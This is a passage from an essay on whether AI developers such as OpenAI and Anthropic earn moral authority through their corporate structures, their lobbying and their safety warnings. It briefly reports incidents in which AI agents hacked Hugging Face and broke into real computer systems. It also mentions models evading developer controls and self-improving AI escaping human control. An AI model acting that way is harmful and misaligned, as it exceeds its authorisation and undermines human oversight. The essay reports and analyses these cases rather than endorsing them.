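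The business is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the charity is called the OpenAI Foundation. When the new structure took effect, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of OpenAI Group and had a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. Microsoft owned 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47 per cent. Shareholders' profits are no longer capped. The Foundation shares in every gain but has lost its claim to everything above the old caps, so it would probably do worse than under the old rules if OpenAI became as profitable as its founders once imagined.

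The attorneys general insisted on several protections in return:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them. Other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, and only with two-thirds of their votes.
- Most directors must be independent of management.
- The Foundation's safety committee can veto the company's actions on safety and security.
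- On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all.

The last condition goes well beyond Delaware's balancing duty, because directors who release an unsafe model can't defend themselves by saying they weighed the danger against the profit. The attorneys general can apparently also intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who neglect the mission, or fails to remove them.

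These protections work only if the Foundation is willing to confront the company, and at first every director of the company also sat on the Foundation's board. Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), said that Altman had selected the current board. He also predicted that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions if the structure lowered its share price in an IPO. Investors' demands would then change the rules again, though this time public officials would have to agree.

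### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an early donor who now has his own AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 for betraying the charity. He wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit business and remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the charity up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

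A jury in Oakland, California, rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. It found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk called the verdict a technicality and announced an appeal, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports.

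Neither the verdict nor the lawsuit proves whether OpenAI stayed true to its mission. The case does show how hard it is for a donor to enforce a charity's purpose. The attorneys general won more by withholding their approval than Musk did at trial, but they also agreed to the removal of the profit cap.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start and has never capped its investors' profits. It relies instead on an unusual way of choosing directors. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees hold a special class of share that carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements should insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*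 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this power would grow in stages, from one of five directors to three. Anthropic would also have to give the trustees advance notice of certain important actions.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October 2026, when one seat was empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. All four have reputations to lose, which makes them harder to pressure. But none of them built his reputation in AI safety, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

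The original arrangement let a large enough majority of investors end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Anthropic called this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Anthropic hadn't published the terms and had never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

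Fried and Reiter see the kill switch as an advantage because it discourages trustees from actions that would ruin investors, but they accept that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little. The second effect matters more to an audience judging whether Anthropic is selfless, because a trustee who can act only with investors' tolerance is poor evidence that the company would put the public ahead of investors.

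### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company uses to describe itself before selling shares to the public. On the cover, the company calls its governance "novel" and tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It adds that financially disinterested trustees will generally elect most of its directors.

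Anthropic also warns buyers that they will have almost no control. Lichtenberg quotes its statement that holders of the public shares generally can't affect the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote". Friedman objected that managers who do good are spending other people's money. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares after reading these warnings would find it hard to make that complaint.

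But the warnings don't specify how much profit the company would give up, or for what. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, found that Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and played down its willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, it will host outside evaluators, but it will adopt its other proposals for slowing down only if its competitors do. The company also says it will fall behind its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Investors who read this would learn that Anthropic's mission might cost them money, but also that its business plan depends on keeping up with competitors.

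Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote so much about the risks to shareholders and so little about the risks to everyone else. The criticism is a little unfair, since securities law requires a company to explain the risks to investors. Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus for the public. If a company had to write one, outsiders could compare what it told them with what it told its investors.

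### What the flotation changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Week's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in the largest flotation in history. Nolan puts its value at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. By late November, it had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

The biggest change in control favoured the founders. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The seven co-founders now jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

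*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can therefore elect the whole board between them. The trust chooses the majority, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. Outside investors are now much less of a threat to the trustees, but the trustees do have to worry about the founders and staff. The flotation made nearly all of the staff millionaires on paper. A similar group reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023.

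The founders' control is weak evidence of selflessness, since many tech founders without a public mission also keep extra votes. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 tech companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. The trust is far more unusual, and it might have been a costly signal if investors had paid less because of it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors would value the shares lower because of the company's public duties. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have sold for with a conventional structure, but a record sale suggests that any discount was bearable.

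The founders have also promised to give away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million shares and had pledged 80 per cent of them. If the company were worth $1 trillion, each stake would be worth roughly $14 billion, and each founder would keep nearly $3 billion. Anthropic itself has put about 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Gifts this large weaken the claim that the founders are motivated by money, but they don't make the company disinterested, because the founders would still be very rich and the causes they support would also gain from a higher share price.

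The flotation also made Anthropic easier to sue. While it was private, a shareholder had to own 2 per cent of the company to challenge how the directors balanced competing interests. That stake would have cost about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its May funding round. Now $2 million of shares is enough. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that, and might care more about the mission than about the share price. They would still have to persuade a judge that the board had exceeded its very wide discretion.

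### Patagonia gives its profits away

Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, and his family went much further in September 2022. They gave all the voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, to a trust that exists to protect the company's purpose. The other 98 per cent went to the Holdfast Collective, a group of non-profits that fights climate change and protects nature. Patagonia was worth about $3 billion and expected to pay the collective about $100 million a year, the profit it didn't need to reinvest.

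The family kept a good deal of influence, since its members and their advisers oversee the trust. It also avoided the large tax bill that a sale would have brought, though it paid about $17.5 million in gift tax. But it gave up the profits, so someone who suspects that Patagonia campaigns for the environment to sell more jackets can now see that the profit from those jackets goes to environmental causes. This comes close to Hansmann's ban on paying out a surplus, even though Patagonia is still a business.

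AI developers would struggle to copy Patagonia's structure. Fried and Reiter list Patagonia among companies that a mission-driven body controls but that have no outside investors, so nobody's returns suffer when the mission comes first. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before its flotation, according to Mowshowitz, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Donors are unlikely to provide that much. A company that needs investors can still accept some limits on profit, however, since Microsoft committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI while OpenAI's profit cap was in force.

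| Arrangement | Who receives profit | Who can change the rules | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | Investors and employees up to a cap; the charity above it | The charity's directors, with the attorneys general's approval for major changes | The attorneys general |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | All shareholders without limit, including the Foundation | The company, subject to the Foundation's veto over its public purpose and the attorneys general's conditions | The Foundation, the attorneys general and large enough shareholders |
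| Anthropic since November 2026 | All shareholders without limit, including its Public Benefit Fund | The board and founders for most matters; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The trust, by replacing directors, and shareholders with $2 million of shares |
| Patagonia since 2022 | The Holdfast Collective, after reinvestment | The trust that holds the voting shares | Mainly the trust itself |

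Patagonia is the strongest of the three on profit but the weakest on enforcement, because the people who run the trust are close to the people who run the company. OpenAI has the strongest outside enforcers because it began as a charity. Anthropic chose its structure freely, so the structure is better evidence of its founders' intentions, but no public official has the special power over it that the attorneys general have over OpenAI.

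### How such structures hold up under pressure

Fried and Reiter know of only one other company that sold shares to profit-seeking investors and let self-appointed guardians of a conflicting mission overrule those investors. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about 20 years. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel.

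Several American states sold their holdings in Unilever. The next year, Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell the ice cream indefinitely, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. In December 2025, that company imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The ousted directors have asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

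Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can hurt investors and their own mission at once, and they count OpenAI's board in 2023 as another example. Two cases are very few to generalise from, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. They also regard guardians' power to harm investors as a defect, but the public could learn nothing about a company's motives from guardians who could never cost investors anything.

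OpenAI and Anthropic have also accepted some real constraints, compared with Google, which put its motto "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus without giving the words legal force. OpenAI wanted to end its charity's control but had to back down, and its directors now work under a safety rule that no ordinary company has. Anthropic is worth about $1 trillion, far more than other listed public benefit corporations such as the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, and disinterested trustees elect most of its board.

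OpenAI's profit cap, the constraint that most resembled a non-profit's, disappeared when a major investor objected to it. Anthropic's trust has not yet publicly faced a comparable demand. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly", according to ABC News. Outsiders may not notice if the trust passes that test, because trustees would probably object to a profitable plan in private, and if the directors then dropped it, the public would see only that no product was released.

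## Whether governments, experts and the public defer to AI developers

AI developers have tried to prove their good faith with warnings, sacrifices and unusual legal structures. They gain moral authority only if an audience defers to them and takes their word because they seem selfless. Governments have had the most chances to defer, because developers keep asking them for rules.

### California's SB 53

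In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier, so the state might seem to have followed a developer's advice.

But California developed SB 53 largely through its own process. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report when he revised SB 53.

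In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 at a politically dangerous time and argued for a stronger version. If so, legislators gave the company only part of what it wanted. Its support probably helped, but selflessness had little to do with why. When other companies call a rule unworkable, a legislator can point to a company that would have to obey the rule and says it can. Anthropic's assurance was useful because the company knew the business and had something to lose.

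### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). That month two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act. On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft of its own.

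Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay the evaluators who checked their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

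*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why campaigners objected to the company's draft bill. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which wouldn't defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft wouldn't require it to consider the harm of not stopping the model. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override SB 53, which Anthropic had supported a year earlier. Nathan Calvin, the campaigner who later debated Anthropic's record with Amodei, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

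Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won, but that the draft handles company security and models that escape containment better than the FRONTIER Act does. Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to want a court involved, since a judge had found in August that the government had punished it illegally. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought the company worried more about officials enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether they could enforce rules against everyone.

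Anthropic soon promised to change the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he hadn't read the result himself.

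Those requests from Congress are the closest thing to deference in this episode. But staff who ask a company to put its ideas into legal language are relying on its knowledge or saving themselves work, and need not think it selfless. The campaigners' anger is better evidence about moral authority. Few people are shocked when an ordinary company lobbies for rules that suit it, so some of these campaigners had probably expected better of Anthropic. Moral authority should fall sharply when an audience notices that its holder has a stake in the outcome, and that seems to have happened here.

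Hashim also recalls Anthropic's long-standing argument that leading in AI would earn it a place in policy discussions in Washington. If Anthropic moderated its demands to keep that place, it had fallen into the same authority trap as large NGOs.

### The White House accord

The US government responded faster to the warnings of September 2026. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Altman had supported him. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in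 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump had been calling the danger a hoax earlier that month, so the warnings and the news that AI models had broken into real computer systems may have changed his view a little. But the accord left out the slowdown, and Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He accepted the parts of the developers' message that fitted his aim of staying ahead of China. Anthropic made this easier by commenting afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the remark better.

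Letting companies police themselves is closer to delegation than to deference, because the White House can take the task back. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering making the accord binding. They had also overruled Anthropic twice that year. The Pentagon rejected the company's moral judgement about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government later rejected its technical judgement that Fable's safeguards were good enough for foreign users.

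### Governments outside the United States

European officials have also followed their own aims. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. The Commission refused within days, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August. That November it proposed postponing separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. The companies had argued that the Act was unclear and would make Europe less competitive. The Commission was already worried about competitiveness, so it could agree with them without believing that Mistral was selfless.

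Canada and Germany put more trust in someone who warns about AI without selling it. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (September 2026) reported that they had given CAN$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. The two governments couldn't yet know whether his approach would work, so they must have relied partly on his judgement. They may have done so more because of his scientific reputation than because he has no shareholders, and Canada has an ordinary interest in funding a laboratory in Montreal. Still, the funding fits Hansmann's theory, which predicts that people who can't check a result will prefer to give their money to a non-profit.

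### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose what they see as a reckless bid for power that the company justifies by appealing to the greater good.

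The website showed about 90 names at first. By the next evening about 430 people had signed, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. The early signatories included Max Tegmark and Nate Soares, who campaign against superhuman AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a former prime minister of Nepal.

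*'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, that in February it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The company's share prospectus and revised safety policy largely support the first two. Its record on the third is mixed, since it sought changes to SB 1047 and circulated the federal draft but also supported SB 53. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is a harsher version of Thompson's argument that sincere belief can give a company licence to favour itself.

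We can't tell from a list of signatures how common a view is among experts. Many of the signatories work outside AI, and some, including Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin of xAI, co-founded AI companies. But Soares and Verdon want opposite policies, so a shared political aim can't explain why both signed. Both think Anthropic should not be trusted to decide for everyone else.

### Bengio's call and the split with the safety movement

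Bengio wasn't among the first signatories, but in October he had made a broader complaint in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He accepted that people inside the companies have good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough, and said that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

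Bengio, Altman and Amodei all spoke at the UN Security Council in September, and Bengio described the other two speeches as very similar to his. In his own, published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he objected that the companies admit to catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions". In the letter he also rejected each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He therefore agrees with the developers about the danger, without having relied on their word, but disagrees about who should deal with it. He has a stake of his own, since the letter invites readers to join LawZero and similar groups.

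Others have left for similar reasons, including Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) blames competition, which he thinks pushes every developer to spend too little on safety. He suspects Anthropic was partly lucky to avoid an incident as serious as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. In October, about 400 scientists, along with Hinton and Bengio, called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

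Losing these people matters to Anthropic because most of its early employees came from the AI safety movement. Nolan reports that Anthropic counted the movement among its closest allies for most of its history, but that some prominent members now see the company as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". By his account, many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day of the flotation and demanded a ban on self-improving AI.

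### Those who still defend the developers

Alexander gives an example of Amodei seeking outside control of AI long before Anthropic existed. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise on policy. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could help avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of developers that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. Alexander also points out that independent experts share at least some of the developers' concern, since 72 per cent of the researchers in the 2024 survey wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

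Anthropic still defends itself by appealing to a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. Amodei argues that this works far better from the frontier, because competitors have little reason to copy a company that has fallen behind. His argument also suggests a reply to Bengio. If the people who care most about safety left, the companies would keep building AI with fewer people inside who might object. Bengio can answer that those people also lend the companies a respectability they don't deserve. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety staff can change from inside, and outsiders see little of that.

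Mowshowitz takes a position between the two camps. He thinks a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He traces the disagreement to how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful work and real concern for the future would be enough, Anthropic looks good and its faults look fixable. If the problem is much harder, being the most careful developer won't save anyone. The two camps could therefore agree on every fact about Anthropic's conduct and still disagree about whether to support it.

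Even the experts who defend AI developers don't treat a developer's word as enough. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the method behind a risk report but agreed that the risk was low, which suggests it was persuaded rather than deferring. Alexander and Mowshowitz argue from the record instead of asking readers to trust the company. Amodei told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day.

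### The public

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). More than three-quarters were confident that universities, research institutions and defence organisations would develop and govern AI in the public's best interests. Respondents had the least confidence in companies and governments, and about a third had little or none.

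The question is useful for judging moral authority because it covers whose side an organisation is on as well as what it knows. But defence organisations did about as well as universities, so people weren't simply favouring peaceful or selfless work. The researchers also collected the answers in 2022, before ChatGPT made the developers famous, and asked about companies in general. Someone who distrusts business might make an exception for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The rush to download Claude at the time is weak evidence of deference, since many people probably just wanted to try it.

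### Whether deference would be justified

Audiences can be wrong about whether to follow an authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally justified if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves.

Raz explained this with the example of an arbitrator. Two people in a dispute ask a third to settle it. The arbitrator should decide based on the reasons that already applied to the two people, such as who did what and what they had agreed. The ruling then replaces their own weighing of those reasons, because the arbitrator would have been no use to them if they reopened the argument.

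On Raz's account, one body can have authority over some people and not others. He suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, even if most people are. Similarly, METR may have little reason to defer to a developer about a model it has tested, while a small country with no AI specialists may have much more reason to.

Suppose, as an invented example, that officials have to judge 100 new models, 20 of which are dangerous. Working alone, they recognise 14 of the dangerous models and wrongly block 8 safe ones. The developer knows which models are dangerous but admits it only half the time, because delay is expensive. Releasing a dangerous model does 10 units of harm, and blocking a safe one does 1.

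| What officials do | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6 | 8 | 68 |
| Follow the developer every time | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Believe its warnings but check its reassurances | 3 | 8 | 38 |

In the last row, where officials believe only the developer's warnings, those warnings stop 10 dangerous models, and officials catch 7 of the other 10 by themselves. This policy still causes the least harm if officials are much worse at recognising dangerous models. If they could recognise only half of them, judging alone would cause 108 units of harm, following the developer 100, and believing only its warnings 58.

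Raz's test therefore gives officials a reason to defer to developers' warnings but not to their reassurances. Officials would still need to check warnings that help the developer, such as a claim that a competitor's model is too dangerous to allow. In September 2026 the White House did nearly the reverse when it set aside the request to slow down and accepted the companies' promise to police themselves.

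Raz later added a second condition, that deciding correctly must matter more than deciding for oneself. Most adults would rather choose their own spouse than let an expert do it, even if the expert would choose better. The same may be true of how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept in return for faster medical research. A developer can help estimate the risk, but its knowledge gives it no special claim to decide how much is acceptable.

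### Rules without public authorisation

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues that people can reject a company's power even if its AI works well. Social media let far more people speak, but many of them still asked why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri quotes an earlier description of these companies as "too concerned with profit to be believed to act in the public interest".

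Some companies have responded by imitating public institutions. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's content decisions and publishes its reasons, much like a court. Abiri accepts that this can make decisions less arbitrary, but says it can justify only how Meta uses its power over public debate, not why Meta should have it. He makes the same objection to AI developers that write "constitutions" for their models.

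Abiri recommends three principles: institutions that people already recognise as authoritative should help set the rules, the reasons for the rules should be given in terms local people find credible, and people should be able to challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. Anthropic publishes and explains Claude's constitution, which partly meets the second principle, but no public body approved the document. SB 53 comes closer to the first. Developers write their own safety plans, but an elected legislature requires them to, and the state can fine them for breaking the law.

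The general public doesn't elect the pope or Amnesty's leaders either, so a lack of public authorisation can't by itself rule out moral authority. But governments can refuse to do what Amnesty asks, whereas a developer that decides how a chatbot will answer a billion people carries out that decision itself. Abiri's argument therefore counts against developers when they make rules for others, and much less when they warn or advise.

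The Pentagon dispute shows a difficulty with relying on public authority. The Defense Department answered to an elected president and Anthropic did not, yet many people thought the company was right to refuse. Abiri's principles don't require obedience to every official demand, because they also call for lawful procedure and a fair chance to object, which Anthropic got in court.
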